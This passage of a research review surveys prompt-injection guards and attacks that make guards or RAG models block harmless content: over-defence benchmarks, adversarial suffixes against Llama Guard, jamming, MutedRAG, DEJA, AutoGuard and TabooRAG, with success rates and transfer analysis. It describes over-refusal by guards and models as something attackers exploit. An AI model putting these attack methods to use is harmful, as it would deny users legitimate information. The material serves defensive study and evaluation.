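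Suppose the word appears in 30% of the attacks and 0.1% of the harmless texts. Its presence then multiplies the odds that a text is an attack by 300. The guard in *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) was trained on 15,666 attacks and 61,089 harmless texts, so the starting odds are about 0.26 to 1. The word would raise them to about 77 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. A guard that relied on the word would rarely be wrong about the training texts that contain it.

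Suppose that in programming documentation, the same word appears in 5% of harmless passages and one passage in a thousand is an attack. The word then multiplies the odds of an attack by only 6, so the correct probability is about 0.6%. A guard trained on the first set of frequencies would still output nearly 99%.

Li and Liu attribute such errors to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that merely accompanied the right answer in training. They gave their own guard every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time. It labelled some as attacks, though no single word is an attack, which is direct evidence of shortcut learning. They also examined a guard from the security company ProtectAI, which mistook a programmer's question about ignoring a warning for an attack. That guard's attention was focused mainly on the word "ignore". Attention weights are only a rough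 guide to why a model reaches a verdict, so the vocabulary test is the stronger evidence.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) examined a simpler detector that adds up one weight for each word or pair of words. Apart from very common words, the words with the largest weights were about tools and system prompts, overriding instructions, and hiding things. These words are also normal in harmless writing about security. Among 872 harmless prompts of this kind, 22.7% contained words about overriding instructions and 39.2% contained words about systems, tools or context. The detector assigned a 0.85 probability of attack to a user's request for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking. Shire and Kim could not read the weights of their two larger detectors in this way, so they only hypothesize that the same explanation applies to them.

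*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), a web-page guard and benchmark for browser agents that preceded *BrowseSafe++*, reports the same problem. It found that detectors memorised the vocabulary of attacks unless their training data included harmless passages that resembled attacks.

### Harmless sentences that sound like attacks

Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure over-defence of this kind. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and again in a collection of harmless texts, with the most frequent word first, and calculated

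Δ*r*(*w*) = *R*_harmless(*w*) − *R*_attack(*w*).

A large positive difference means that a word is common in attacks and rare elsewhere. The language model GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed words with no real connection to attacks, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini used these words to write 339 harmless sentences: 113 with one of the words, 113 with two and 113 with three. The model and human reviewers checked that none contained an injection.

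The table shows how often each guard flagged these sentences, how often it flagged other harmless text, and how many real attacks it caught.

| Guard | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless text flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
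| GPT-4o, prompted to act as a guard | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard (Li and Liu's own) | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

The first three guards flagged nearly every NotInject sentence, but they also flagged about two thirds or more of the other harmless text, so attack-like words explain only part of their errors. The effect of the words is clearer in ProtectAI's guard, which flagged three times as many NotInject sentences as other harmless texts. Llama Guard 3 passed almost everything, including most attacks. Meta designed it to detect harmful content in general, but this test was for prompt injection.

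A language model wrote the NotInject sentences, and people use these words in many more ways than the sentences show. Li and Liu think the set may understate over-defence in specialised fields such as medicine and finance.

### What retraining fixes and what it leaves

InjecGuard's low rate in the table comes from a remedy based on the vocabulary test. Li and Liu had first added attacks in formats that were scarce in the training data, such as email and HTML. The guard then caught more attacks, but the share of NotInject sentences it flagged rose from 24.8% to 35.7%. To reduce this, they had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences around the words that the guard had wrongly flagged, added these to the training data and trained the guard again from scratch. The share fell to 12.7%, and the guard caught slightly more attacks.

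InjecGuard is now called PIGuard. The conference paper, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports a 30.4% lead over the best existing guard, compared with 30.8% in the first version. Mozilla.ai's documentation for *InjecGuard* lists PIGuard as the maintained successor.

The test probably overstates how well the remedy works, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training sentences and the NotInject sentences from the same kind of prompt. Harmless text from other sources may still trigger the guard. *PIGuard onnx*, the Hugging Face model card for a third-party adaptation of the guard, warns that the adaptation blocks too much harmless text at the usual threshold of 0.5 and recommends 0.9.

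Shire and Kim's experiments show how poorly such a remedy can carry over. They wrote 600 harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts and took another 872 from three public collections of conversations and instructions, keeping those that touched on subjects such as security or system prompts. The best of the three detectors they trained, built on the language model DeBERTa, wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary test prompts, but 48.1% of the prompts they had written and 31.4% of the public ones.

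Next, Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts with security vocabulary to the training data. The retrained detector flagged 0.1% of the prompts they had written and 31.0% of the public ones. The share flagged by a second detector fell from 48.4% to 1.2% for the written prompts, but only from 46.1% to 39.0% for the public ones. Both detectors had learned to pass sentences like those in the added data, but they still flagged real people's prompts about as often as before. Shire and Kim did not try adding training data that resembled the public prompts, which might work better.

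A stricter threshold didn't solve the problem either. The DeBERTa detector gave 32.1% of the suspicious-sounding prompts a score of at least 0.9 and 62.8% a score of at most 0.1, so moving the threshold between those values changes few verdicts. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on all three detectors and required an F1 score of at least 0.95. F1 combines how many attacks a detector catches with how many of its alarms are correct. Every detector that met this requirement flagged at least 22.6% of the public prompts on average.

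The form of a text, as well as its vocabulary, affects whether a guard flags it. The DeBERTa detector flagged 59.1% of public prompts with an instruction-like construction, such as a request to play a role or run a script, and 24.7% of the rest. Shire and Kim also repackaged harmless prompts as values in JSON (a data format that tools often return), inside surrounding text, or behind a prefix that resembled a system prompt, and the detector flagged 81% of them. That figure combines all three changes, and the prefix may make a borderline prompt look like a genuine attack. But a guard also receives a web page comment inside markup and other people's text, so tests on bare sentences may understate how often such a comment triggers it.

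Most ready-made guards that developers can download did somewhat better on the full set of 1,472 prompts. Meta's PromptGuard 2 flagged 15.2%, a small version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 18.0% and ProtectAI's guard flagged 21.6%, but DeBERTa-PI flagged 80.4%. The two Meta guards also missed more than half of the injections. ProtectAI's guard caught 85.8% of the attacks here but 48.6% in Li and Liu's test, so these rates depend heavily on the test set.

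Other researchers now routinely test for over-defence. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, generated tests for particular contexts and trained a guard on them. They report that it missed far fewer attacks and raised far fewer false alarms on their own data, and also did well on outside benchmarks. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses the NotInject idea to check whether a detector that does well on attacks and ordinary text also blocks harmless text that resembles attacks.

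### Text designed to trigger a guard

Nobody wrote the sentences that caused these false alarms to get a particular document blocked. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang and colleagues, first released in 2024 and revised in 2025) appears to be the first systematic study of causing false alarms on purpose. In its main experiments, the attacker adds a short text to the prompt template in a user's software, so the text accompanies every request the user sends.

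A planted trigger only has to change the guard's verdict on one source. Zhang and colleagues set a harder goal, because their text *t* has to work on a whole set *M* of safe requests. If *f* is again the guard's verdict, this means:

*f*(*m*) = 0 and *f*(*m* + *t*) = 1 for every *m* in *M*.

The researchers measured the share of safe requests that the guard flagged once the text was in place. The test requests included general questions, programming tasks, mathematics problems and reading exercises, and the researchers had not used any of them to develop the texts.

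The researchers used an automated search, with full access to the guard's parameters, to find texts that triggered the guard on many requests. The search favoured short texts and penalised any resemblance to openly harmful ones. The resulting texts were roughly 35 to 55 characters long and often made little sense to a reader. The table shows the share of safe requests that each version of Llama Guard flagged, depending on where the text was placed. For the last column, the researchers also banned a list of toxic words.

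| Guard | At the end | At the start | At a random place | At a random place, toxic words banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% | 81.8% |

Each new version of Llama Guard was easier to trigger than the one before. Placing the text at a random position made the attack harder, since the same text had to work wherever it landed. Banning toxic words from the text made the attack much less effective against the first two versions but barely changed the result for Llama Guard 3. A moderator who searches comments for offensive words would therefore miss many of these texts, but might still notice a string of nonsense.

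Llama Guard 3 flagged only 0.3% of the NotInject sentences in Li and Liu's test. That result is not strictly comparable with Zhang and colleagues', because Li and Liu asked the guard to look for prompt injection, while Zhang and colleagues let it look for harmful content as usual. Still, a guard with almost no accidental false alarms can evidently be easy to trigger on purpose, so an operator can learn little about this risk from a low over-defence score.

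The search needed the guard's parameters, which Meta publishes for Llama Guard. Zhang and colleagues also tried a search that could only submit texts and see the verdicts. Against Llama Guard 3, it succeeded 85.1% of the time with the text at the end of a request and 86.6% at the start, but only 51.3% at a random place. Someone who posts a comment may have even less information, because they often don't know which guard an agent uses and can't see its verdict. The texts also worked less often on models other than the one they were made for. The researchers tried two defences, and both greatly reduced the guard's normal accuracy.

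### From a short request to a long page

Zhang and colleagues tested requests of about 100 to 3,000 characters, and the attack succeeded less often on the longer ones. Their general questions usually had fewer than 300 characters, while many logic and programming tasks had more than 1,000. A 37-character text makes up about 11% of the total when added to a 300-character request, 1.2% when added to a 3,000-character request, and less than 0.04% when added to a 100,000-character web page. Pages in the *BrowseSafe* benchmark run to 80,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read text), perhaps a hundred times the length of the study's longest requests. The 98.8% therefore doesn't measure the chance that a short comment gets a long page blocked.

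Llama Guard detects requests for harmful content, and the search for triggering text began from such requests. A guard that screens web pages for prompt injection was trained on other examples, so the same text may not trigger it.

However, someone who posts a comment has some advantages over the attacker in the study. Many sites allow comments of several paragraphs. The commenter can also tailor the text to the one page it has to work on, while most of the texts in the study had to work on requests from several kinds of task. If moderators are slow, the comment can even be an undisguised injection.

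The detection rate of a guard that reads whole pages roughly estimates how often an undisguised injection would work as a trigger, because every attack the guard catches gets the page flagged. The *BrowseSafe* study tested guards from 2025 on complete HTML pages. Its own guard caught 84.1% of attacks, GPT-5 caught 79% to 82% depending on its settings, and the larger version of PromptGuard 2 caught 22.1%. A weak guard is a poor target because it would miss most planted triggers along with most real attacks.

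Averaged over more than 20 models, accuracy was 84.9% for attacks with familiar, explicit phrases and 74.6% for attacks disguised as normal content, so an attacker who wants the text detected would choose explicit phrases. But the models were better at finding text in hidden parts of the page's code than in visible paragraphs, and most platforms let outsiders post only visible text. The benchmark's visible attacks were rewritten to suit the page, though, and a deliberate trigger would not need to be.

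*LongPIBench* (2026) measures detectors' false positives and false negatives on long inputs, using attack text that poses as an authority. Researchers could study planted triggers with such benchmarks by also recording whether the user lost a legitimate source.

### Splitting the page and combining the verdicts

Many guard models can't read a long page in one go. InjecGuard reads at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words. A developer can discard everything after the limit, which would let an attacker hide text at the end of a page, or split the page into chunks and have the guard check each one. *BrowseSafe* splits pages that exceed the limit into chunks that don't overlap, and the guard classifies them in parallel to save time.

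Splitting the page into chunks largely removes the protection that its length provided. In a chunk of 512 tokens, or about 2,000 characters, a 37-character text again makes up nearly 2% of the guard's input, which is within the range that Zhang and colleagues tested. The commenter can't easily predict where in a chunk the comment will land, because that depends on everything above it on the page, so the study's results for a random position are the closest match.

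A chunk boundary may also split the planted passage and weaken it. If boundaries fall at arbitrary points, the chance of a split is (*L* − 1)/*T* for a passage of *L* tokens and chunks of *T* tokens. With 512-token chunks, the chance is about 2% for a 10-token passage and 39% for a 200-token comment, though one of the comment's two pieces may still be enough to trigger the guard.

The software then combines the verdicts on individual chunks into one verdict for the page. *BrowseSafe* flags the whole page if the guard flags any chunk, and *WebSentinel* does the same with comments, forms and other segments. The agent then receives a notice instead of the page's content, so one flagged chunk keeps it from reading any of the others.

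As with *WebSentinel*, the rule also multiplies accidental false alarms. If the guard wrongly flags a clean chunk with probability *p*, and its errors on different chunks are independent, it flags a clean page of *n* chunks with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the guard wrongly flags each clean chunk with probability *p* = 1%, and errors are independent, it will flag about 33% of clean 40-chunk pages (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). With *p* = 5%, it will flag 87%. To flag only 1% of these pages, it could wrongly flag only about one clean chunk in 4,000. Errors on the same page are probably not independent, because a page about computer security may contain suspicious words from beginning to end. If false alarms cluster on such pages, the share of clean pages flagged is lower, though it can't fall below *p*.

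The 33% is an illustration, not an estimate for *BrowseSafe*. Its developers set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate and tested the guard on whole pages, where the published accuracy figures imply a rate of just under 2%. The calculation matters more for an operator who assumes that a guard's error rate on short texts also holds for long pages. *WAInjectBench* (2025), for instance, tests detectors on separate pieces of web text, including comments and repository issues, so its false-positive rates apply to parts of a page rather than whole pages.

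Averaging the scores avoids most of these false alarms. Suppose a planted comment gives one chunk a score of 0.95, and the other 39 chunks score 0.02 each. The average is

(0.95 + 39 × 0.02) / 40 ≈ 0.043,

far below a threshold of 0.5, so the page passes. To push the average above the threshold, an attacker would need scores of 0.95 in 21 of the 40 chunks, which means writing about half the page. But a real attack in one chunk would produce the same average and reach the agent unnoticed. An attacker who controls a page could also add harmless text until the average is low enough.

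A developer could instead require two flagged chunks. With the same 1% error rate and independent errors, this would lower the share of clean 40-chunk pages flagged from 33% to about 6%. A single short trigger would no longer get a page rejected, but the guard would also let through a page with a single short attack. Someone who wants the page rejected could still post a second comment further down.

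None of these rules can separate a planted trigger from a real attack, because the two may be the same text. The rules use only the guard's scores, and the guard correctly gives both a high score. The rules set how much suspicious text is needed to block a page, so any change that makes pages harder to block also lets more attacks through.

### Pages that already contain suspicious-looking code

A guard also reacts to the site owner's own content. Ordinary websites contain many elements that resemble hidden injections, such as code comments, invisible labels for screen readers and hidden form fields with security tokens. The *BrowseSafe* benchmark therefore adds harmless elements like these, called distractors, to both its clean and its malicious pages.

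The models averaged 90.2% accuracy on pages without distractors, 81.2% on pages with three, and between 79.4% and 82.9% on pages with more. The researchers conclude that many detectors mistake the structure of a complex page for malicious intent. That is plausible, but the accuracy figure gives equal weight to attacks caught and clean pages passed. The drop could come from more false alarms, more missed attacks or both, so it doesn't show how many more clean pages the models flagged.

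The individual models' scores imply that, across the whole benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged about 26% of clean pages when it answered immediately and about 6% when it reasoned first, counting refusals as flags. Reasoning did not help the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which flagged 27% to 28% either way.

Outsiders can't usually add hidden fields or notes to a site's code, so they can't create most of these distractors. The levelling-off after three also suggests that adding more harmless ones would achieve little. But if the owner's code already gives a page a fairly high score, a mild comment may push it over the threshold. Elaborate pages would then be easier targets than plain ones. Researchers could test this by adding the same comment to both.

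## Retrieved passages that make the assistant itself refuse

A planted passage can keep the user from getting an answer even in a system with no guard, because the model that writes the answer also reads the passage and may refuse. Researchers have mostly studied this in RAG systems, where the attacker adds a blocking document to the collection and the model then refuses to answer a harmless question.

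Every blocking document must meet two conditions. The search step has to fetch it for the user's question, and the model then has to withhold an answer because of it. If *F* means that the system fetches the document and *N* means that the user gets no answer, the attack succeeds with probability

*P*(*F* and *N*) = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*N* | *F*).

Most blocking documents therefore have one part that resembles the question and another that provokes the refusal.

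### Jamming with a single document

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this attack jamming. Their attacker can add one document to the collection and keep editing it, but can't change anyone else's. The attacker can also ask the system questions and read its answers, but doesn't know which model or search component it uses. In one example, a business owner wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. A refusal suits the owner better than a false answer because it contains no claim for the user to check, and models often decline questions anyway.

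The attacker in the study knows the exact wording of the question and puts it at the start of the document. This was enough for the search step to fetch over 97% of the documents. For the part that provokes the refusal, Shafran and colleagues compared three kinds of text:

- a direct order to disregard the other documents and refuse
- a short passage by GPT-4 that makes the question look unanswerable
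- a text found by automated trial and error, which contains no order and often makes no sense to a reader

The tests used six open models and 100 questions from each of two collections, leaving out questions that a model couldn't answer before the attack. Although the model normally received four genuine documents alongside the planted one, the trial-and-error texts blocked 28% to 73% of the questions, depending on the model, the collection and the search component. Llama-2-7B was among the easiest models to jam (58% to 72%) and Mistral-7B was the hardest (28% to 45%). Direct orders blocked up to 90% of the questions, while passages written by GPT-4 blocked at most 53%.

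These figures count any failure to answer, regardless of the stated reason. The system's prompt instructed the model to say "I don't know" if it couldn't answer, and many of the blocked answers contained those words, so safety training can't fully explain the failures.

Shafran and colleagues report that "safer" models were easier to jam. Llama-2-7B had the best overall score of the compared models on DecodingTrust, a benchmark of trustworthiness, and was also the most vulnerable. The link is plausible, since a model that refuses readily gives an attacker more ways to trigger a refusal, but the evidence for it is weak. The comparison covers only three models, one of them represented by a variant, and rankings on other safety benchmarks mostly didn't match the models' resistance to jamming.

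A smaller test of 20 questions supports the earlier point that a trigger can work without the model obeying it. The researchers used versions of three models that other teams had trained to ignore orders in retrieved text. On Mistral-7B, a training method called StruQ reduced the success rate of direct orders from 55–70% to 20–25%, but the success rate of the trial-and-error texts rose from 25–35% to 50–65%. Another method, SecAlign, held both kinds of text to 20% or less on all three models. Training can therefore help against text that gives no orders, but a model that resists orders may still be vulnerable to such text.

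Someone who can only post a comment would struggle to repeat the trial-and-error attack. It took about 160 rounds on average with 32 variants in each, or roughly 5,000 questions to the target system for every question blocked. The resulting text is also easy to spot, because its average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 291, compared with 16 for genuine documents. When users reworded the question, the attack succeeded only 2% to 16% of the time. The system still retrieved the document in most of those cases, so the refusal depended heavily on the question's exact wording.

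Shafran and colleagues also ran the search directly against three commercial models of the time, using ten questions for each. It blocked answers to three questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

### MutedRAG and overtly dangerous content

A more direct way to provoke a refusal is to show the model something its developer trained it to refuse. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Hoist with His Own Petard* with an attack called MutedRAG. The attacker can add texts to the collection, but can't read the collection or query the model. Each planted text contains a request for help with something dangerous, taken from a public benchmark of 100 harmful behaviours.

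Suo and colleagues point out that a model may ignore the dangerous request and answer the user's question from the other documents, so they surround the request with text that directs the model away from that question. MutedRAG therefore depends on the model following this text to some extent, because the model has to turn to the dangerous request before its safety training can make it refuse. A comment that merely mentions something dangerous would probably work less well.

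The researchers tested eight models on thousands of questions from three standard sets, again leaving out questions the system couldn't answer even without the attack. The table covers the version of the attack in which the attacker knows nothing about the search component and plants one text per question. The second column is calculated from the published success rates.

| Question set | Planted text fetched | GPT-4 gave no answer when it was fetched | GPT-4 blocked overall | Range for all eight models |
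|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 100% | 79% | 79% | 65–97% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 27% | 25% | 32–69% without GPT-4 |
| MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 25% | 26–65% without GPT-4 |

The attack blocked more than 60% of questions in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and question set. These include all eight results on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. On the other two sets, GPT-4 answered about 70% of the questions for which it received the planted text. Suo and colleagues suggest that stronger models stay focused on the user's question.

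One planted text can also block several questions. In a second version of the attack, the attacker knows the search component and writes each text to match a group of similar questions. On HotpotQA, 785 texts were retrieved for about 98% of the 4,232 questions, and GPT-3.5 failed to answer 92% of all the questions. The texts made up 0.015% of the collection.

All eight models are now old, and these methods do much worse on newer ones. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on GPT-5.2, MutedRAG blocked only 2% to 6% of questions and jamming blocked 20% to 25%. The paper's own attack, described in the next section, did far better.

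### DEJA and answers that say nothing

An operator can count refusals and investigate when they become more frequent. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that avoids this kind of detection by making the model give a fluent answer with no useful content, which the paper calls a soft failure. For example, when asked about the origin of a well-known song, the model discusses the song but avoids any definite statement because the sources supposedly conflict.

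The DEJA attack works under nearly the same conditions as jamming. The attacker adds one document per question and sees only the system's answers. The document stays on topic but presents the answer as disputed or impossible to settle. Another language model writes and revises the document until the system's answers become vague enough.

Zhang and colleagues measured vagueness by having a language model score each answer on whether it resolved the question, how specific its facts were, and how much new information it contained. A middle range of scores counted as a soft failure and a lower range as an outright refusal. They used 100 questions from each of three sets, one about personal finance, and checked the automatic scores against those of four graduate students.

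With the main search component, DEJA caused soft failures in 80% to 98% of cases on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, and outright refusals in less than 15%. On Natural Questions with Llama-2-7B, it caused 92% soft failures and 1% refusals, while jamming, adapted to the same goal, caused 39% soft failures and 33% refusals.

The planted documents are also harder to notice than jamming texts. On Natural Questions, a perplexity test barely distinguished them from genuine documents, and on the finance questions they looked more natural than the genuine ones. Giving the model more documents didn't weaken the attack. With Mistral-7B, soft failures rose from 86% with four documents to 92% with ten. Jamming did become less effective with more documents, falling for example from 72% with three to 26% with ten on Vicuna-7B.

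A DEJA document includes a bridge that leads smoothly from the question to the claims of doubt. In a test on HotpotQA, removing the bridge lowered soft failures from 81% to 71% but raised outright refusals from 13% to 24%, so the total hardly changed. An attacker who wants a question to go unanswered could therefore be careless about style, unless they also want to avoid suspicion.

Zhang and colleagues attribute soft failures to safety training, which teaches models to hedge when uncertain. But hedging is also a reasonable response to a document that reports conflicting evidence. The model's mistake is treating the document as reliable. This makes DEJA closer to misinformation than to the triggers in the previous section, so a guard that scans for dangerous text or planted instructions has little to detect.

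### A comment on a page that the system already fetches

All three attacks have to get their text into the search results, whereas a comment on a popular page is on a page that already appears there. *P*(*F*) in the formula above then becomes the chance that the system fetches the page anyway. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's wording or repeat it in the comment, and can use the whole comment to provoke a refusal.

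The comment may also reach the agent on more questions than a jamming document would, because agents often fetch the same popular page for many related questions. Jamming documents were never retrieved for any question other than their own. However, the comment would have to provoke a refusal for each question.

However, the comment is automatically retrieved with the useful text only if the system treats the page as one unit. Many RAG systems split pages into short passages and index each one separately. If the comment ends up in a different passage from the useful text, it has to match the user's question by itself, just as a blocking document does.

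The second condition may also be harder to meet, because a short comment is a much smaller share of what the model reads than one document out of five, and the text around it answers the question. The success rates above therefore may not apply to comments.

### AutoGuard and text meant to stop malicious agents

The best evidence on text added to an existing page comes from a defence. Lee and Park (2026), in *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents*, propose that site owners add text to their own pages to make malicious agents refuse to continue. Their system, AutoGuard, uses a language model to write candidate texts, tests them against several agents and keeps the one that works best overall. The text, which human visitors normally don't see, presents the agent's task as harmful or unauthorised.

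The test agents had instructions to collect personal data from a university site, write divisive comments about a politician on a news site, or look for security holes. Their instructions also included tricks to get around safety training. The agents ran on five commercial models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

| Text on the page | Agent refused | Agent completed the harmful task |
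|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 78% |
| A simple order to refuse | 20.9% | 73.2% |
| A simple legal warning | 22.3% | 71.1% |
| AutoGuard | 80.9% | 9.1% |

The wording evidently matters a great deal, since the two simple texts had little effect. The text's position on the page hardly matters. GPT-4o refused between 87% and 98% of the time whether the text was at the start, middle or end. That would help an outsider, who usually can't choose where a comment appears. Lee and Park also inserted the text into real university and news pages as the agent read them, without changing the live sites, and GPT-4o refused at least about 97% of the time.

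Outsiders usually can't hide text, but AutoGuard also worked when its text was visible. In a test with a browser agent that ran on GPT-5.1 and looked at the screen, it reduced the success rate for data collection from 94% to 0%. It was less effective against divisive comments, where the success rate fell from 88% to 48%.

Safety training again explains only part of the effect. Lee and Park tested a version of Llama 3.3 that had been modified to remove its tendency to refuse. With AutoGuard's text on the page, the model refused to collect personal data in 96% of cases, compared with 5% without it. They conclude that the model also follows the text as an instruction.

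These agents were doing something harmful, so the text gave them a true reason to stop. Its effect on harmless agents is more relevant to planted triggers. Lee and Park added the text to the sites in WebArena, a benchmark of ordinary web tasks, and the success rate of an agent on GPT-4o fell from 13.1% to between 4.4% and 5%, a relative drop of more than 60%. The success rate doesn't show whether the agent refused tasks or failed them in some other way. The 13.1% is the benchmark's official figure, so differences in the set-up may also account for part of the drop.

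A milder wording that told agents not to stop harmless work brought the success rate back to between 13.8% and 16%, but it also let more malicious agents through. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's refusals to look for security holes fell from 97% to 46%, though some other models refused as often as before. Lee and Park prefer the stronger text and suggest using it only on sensitive pages, such as member directories. An outsider who plants a trigger has no reason to choose the milder wording or avoid public pages.

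### How a filter can complete the attack

A filter can defend against a blocking document by removing it before the model reads it, which restores the original collection. But if the attacker put the blocking text in a comment on a legitimate page, a filter that removes the whole page also keeps the legitimate content from the model, as the attacker intended.

Suppose the filter detects the planted text with probability *p*, and undetected text stops the model from answering with probability *a*. A separate document succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)*a*. With a comment, the user loses the page's information with probability

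*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*.

A better filter makes the separate document less likely to succeed but the attack on the commented page more likely to. If *a* is 30%, raising *p* from 50% to 90% cuts the separate document's success rate from 15% to 3% and increases the chance of losing the commented page from 65% to 93%.

This argument is an inference from how such filters work, not a measured result, and it assumes that the filter removes whole pages. Once the page is gone, the model can still answer from the other documents, so an attacker who wants the question to go unanswered fails unless that page was the only good source. An attacker who only wants the page ignored has succeeded.

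Li and colleagues found that a guard can prevent such refusals. One attack they tested, from *SafeRAG* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on RAG systems, plants a false safety warning among correct passages. On HotpotQA questions, it stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 87.7% of the time. When a guard screened new uploads and kept flagged ones out of the collection, the rate fell to 0%. The researchers deliberately left existing documents unscreened so that the guard wouldn't remove harmless text. But a comment added to an old page is new text in an existing document. If the system fetches the page again and screens it as a new upload, it may discard a document it had held safely for years.

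Lee and Park come closest to measuring the unfavourable half. Attackers might use a second model to delete suspicious text before their agent reads a page. This filter defeated AutoGuard, and the agents collected personal data in 79% of cases. Lee and Park then deliberately wrapped the personal data in text that looked like an attack. The filter deleted both, and the agents' success rate fell to 8%. On the news site, the filter deleted the entire article, but the agent still wrote generic comments from what it already knew about the politician.

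Here, a site owner with full control over the page put the wrapping around the text that the filter deleted. A stranger's comment would only appear near the useful text, so a filter that deletes individual passages might leave the rest of the page alone.

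## Whether a trigger that works on one model works on another

Someone who plants text on a public page seldom knows which guard or model will read it. Operators rarely say which guard they use, and agents with many different guards may visit a popular page. The attacker could test the text on a live system, but repeated tests may expose the attack. The jamming attack by Shafran and colleagues, for example, needed thousands of tests for every question it blocked. A less conspicuous method is to develop the text on a model the attacker controls, then plant it in the hope that other models react too. A trigger transfers when it works on a model other than the one used to develop it.

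Suppose that a share *q*ᵢ of the agents reading a page use guard *i*, and that the trigger works on that guard with probability *s*ᵢ. The expected share of agents affected is

*q*₁*s*₁ + *q*₂*s*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*s*ₙ.

A trigger that works 60% of the time on every guard affects 60% of agents, whereas a trigger that always works, but only on a guard used by 5% of agents, affects 5%.

### Odd word sequences

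Zhang and colleagues developed short, often meaningless texts to trigger Llama Guard 3, and these succeeded 98.8% of the time when added to the end of a safe request. The same texts succeeded on 65.8% of requests with Llama Guard 2, 54.8% with the chat model Vicuna, 27.8% with the first Llama Guard and 0.7% with GPT-4o.

The researchers conclude that transfer works better between models with similar architectures or training data, noting that Llama Guard 2 and 3 both descend from Llama 3 models. This explains only part of the pattern. The texts worked about twice as often on Vicuna as on the first Llama Guard, though both descend from Llama 2. The first Llama Guard should have been the more vulnerable of the two, because it does the same job as Llama Guard 3.

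Some models are easier to trigger than others. Texts developed for each model separately and inserted at random places succeeded 94.3% of the time on Vicuna, 79.6% on Llama Guard 2 and 53.5% on the first Llama Guard. Transferred texts also did worst on the first Llama Guard, but they did better on Llama Guard 2 than on Vicuna, as one would expect if shared ancestry helps texts transfer.

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that step-by-step reasoning makes GPT-4o less sensitive to meaningless text, but they did not compare one model with and without reasoning. Even a search run directly against GPT-4o succeeded only 12.0% to 15.5% of the time, so the 0.7% transfer success rate reflects a difficult target as well as poor transfer. All these models are now old.

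*ThinkTrap* (2025) studies a different effect, prompts that make a model produce extremely long answers. Prompts developed on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model transferred poorly even within the same model family, but well to models fine-tuned on the same data. On brand-new models, most answers stayed below 800 tokens, against a maximum of 4,096. Shared training data may therefore matter more for transfer than shared architecture.

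Transfer can be even weaker for images, which outsiders can often attach to reviews. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made small changes to harmless photographs so that guards would reject them. The changes worked 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the guard they were made for, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the other three. Two of the four guards come from the same project and have similar designs, yet transfer between them was just as poor. The method targets the internal representation of one guard's vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers, and the researchers attribute the poor transfer to the guards having different encoders.

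Shi and colleagues consider poor transfer an advantage for an attacker who runs a competing service, because the photographs would then not trigger the attacker's own guard. That attacker has to know which guard the rival uses. The same photographs would mostly have no effect if someone posted them on a public page without that knowledge.

### TabooRAG and shared ideas of risk

Developers of different models train them to refuse many of the same things. Li and colleagues call this overlap in risk categories and refusal criteria "alignment homogeneity" and argue that it lets one text provoke refusals from many models. Their attack, TabooRAG, plants a document that makes answering a harmless question look risky, for instance by suggesting that the answer could endanger people or breach a legal restriction. The document contains no order to refuse and no strange wording.

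The attacker can add one document per question to a collection, but can't edit existing documents, see how the target system works or query it repeatedly. A language model writes the document and revises it until the attacker's own test system fetches it and refuses to answer. The attacker then plants the document in the target system without further testing. On average this took nine calls to language models per question, compared with 3,913 for jamming.

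Li and colleagues tested nine models on 200 questions from each of three standard sets, leaving out questions that a model couldn't answer before the attack. GPT-5.2 wrote the documents, and DeepSeek-V3.2 served as the test model. The table shows the percentage of questions blocked, first without a filter and then with Meta's Prompt-Guard screening new documents for prompt injection.

| Model | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
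|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.6 → 60.5 | 53.0 → 52.9 | 61.3 → 60.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 69.6 → 66.1 | 50.3 → 49.7 | 62.4 → 50.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.8 → 62.0 | 53.3 → 52.6 | 68.3 → 63.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.1 → 62.3 | 46.0 → 45.2 | 64.5 → 56.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.2 → 62.8 | 56.4 → 55.7 | 80.0 → 68.9 |
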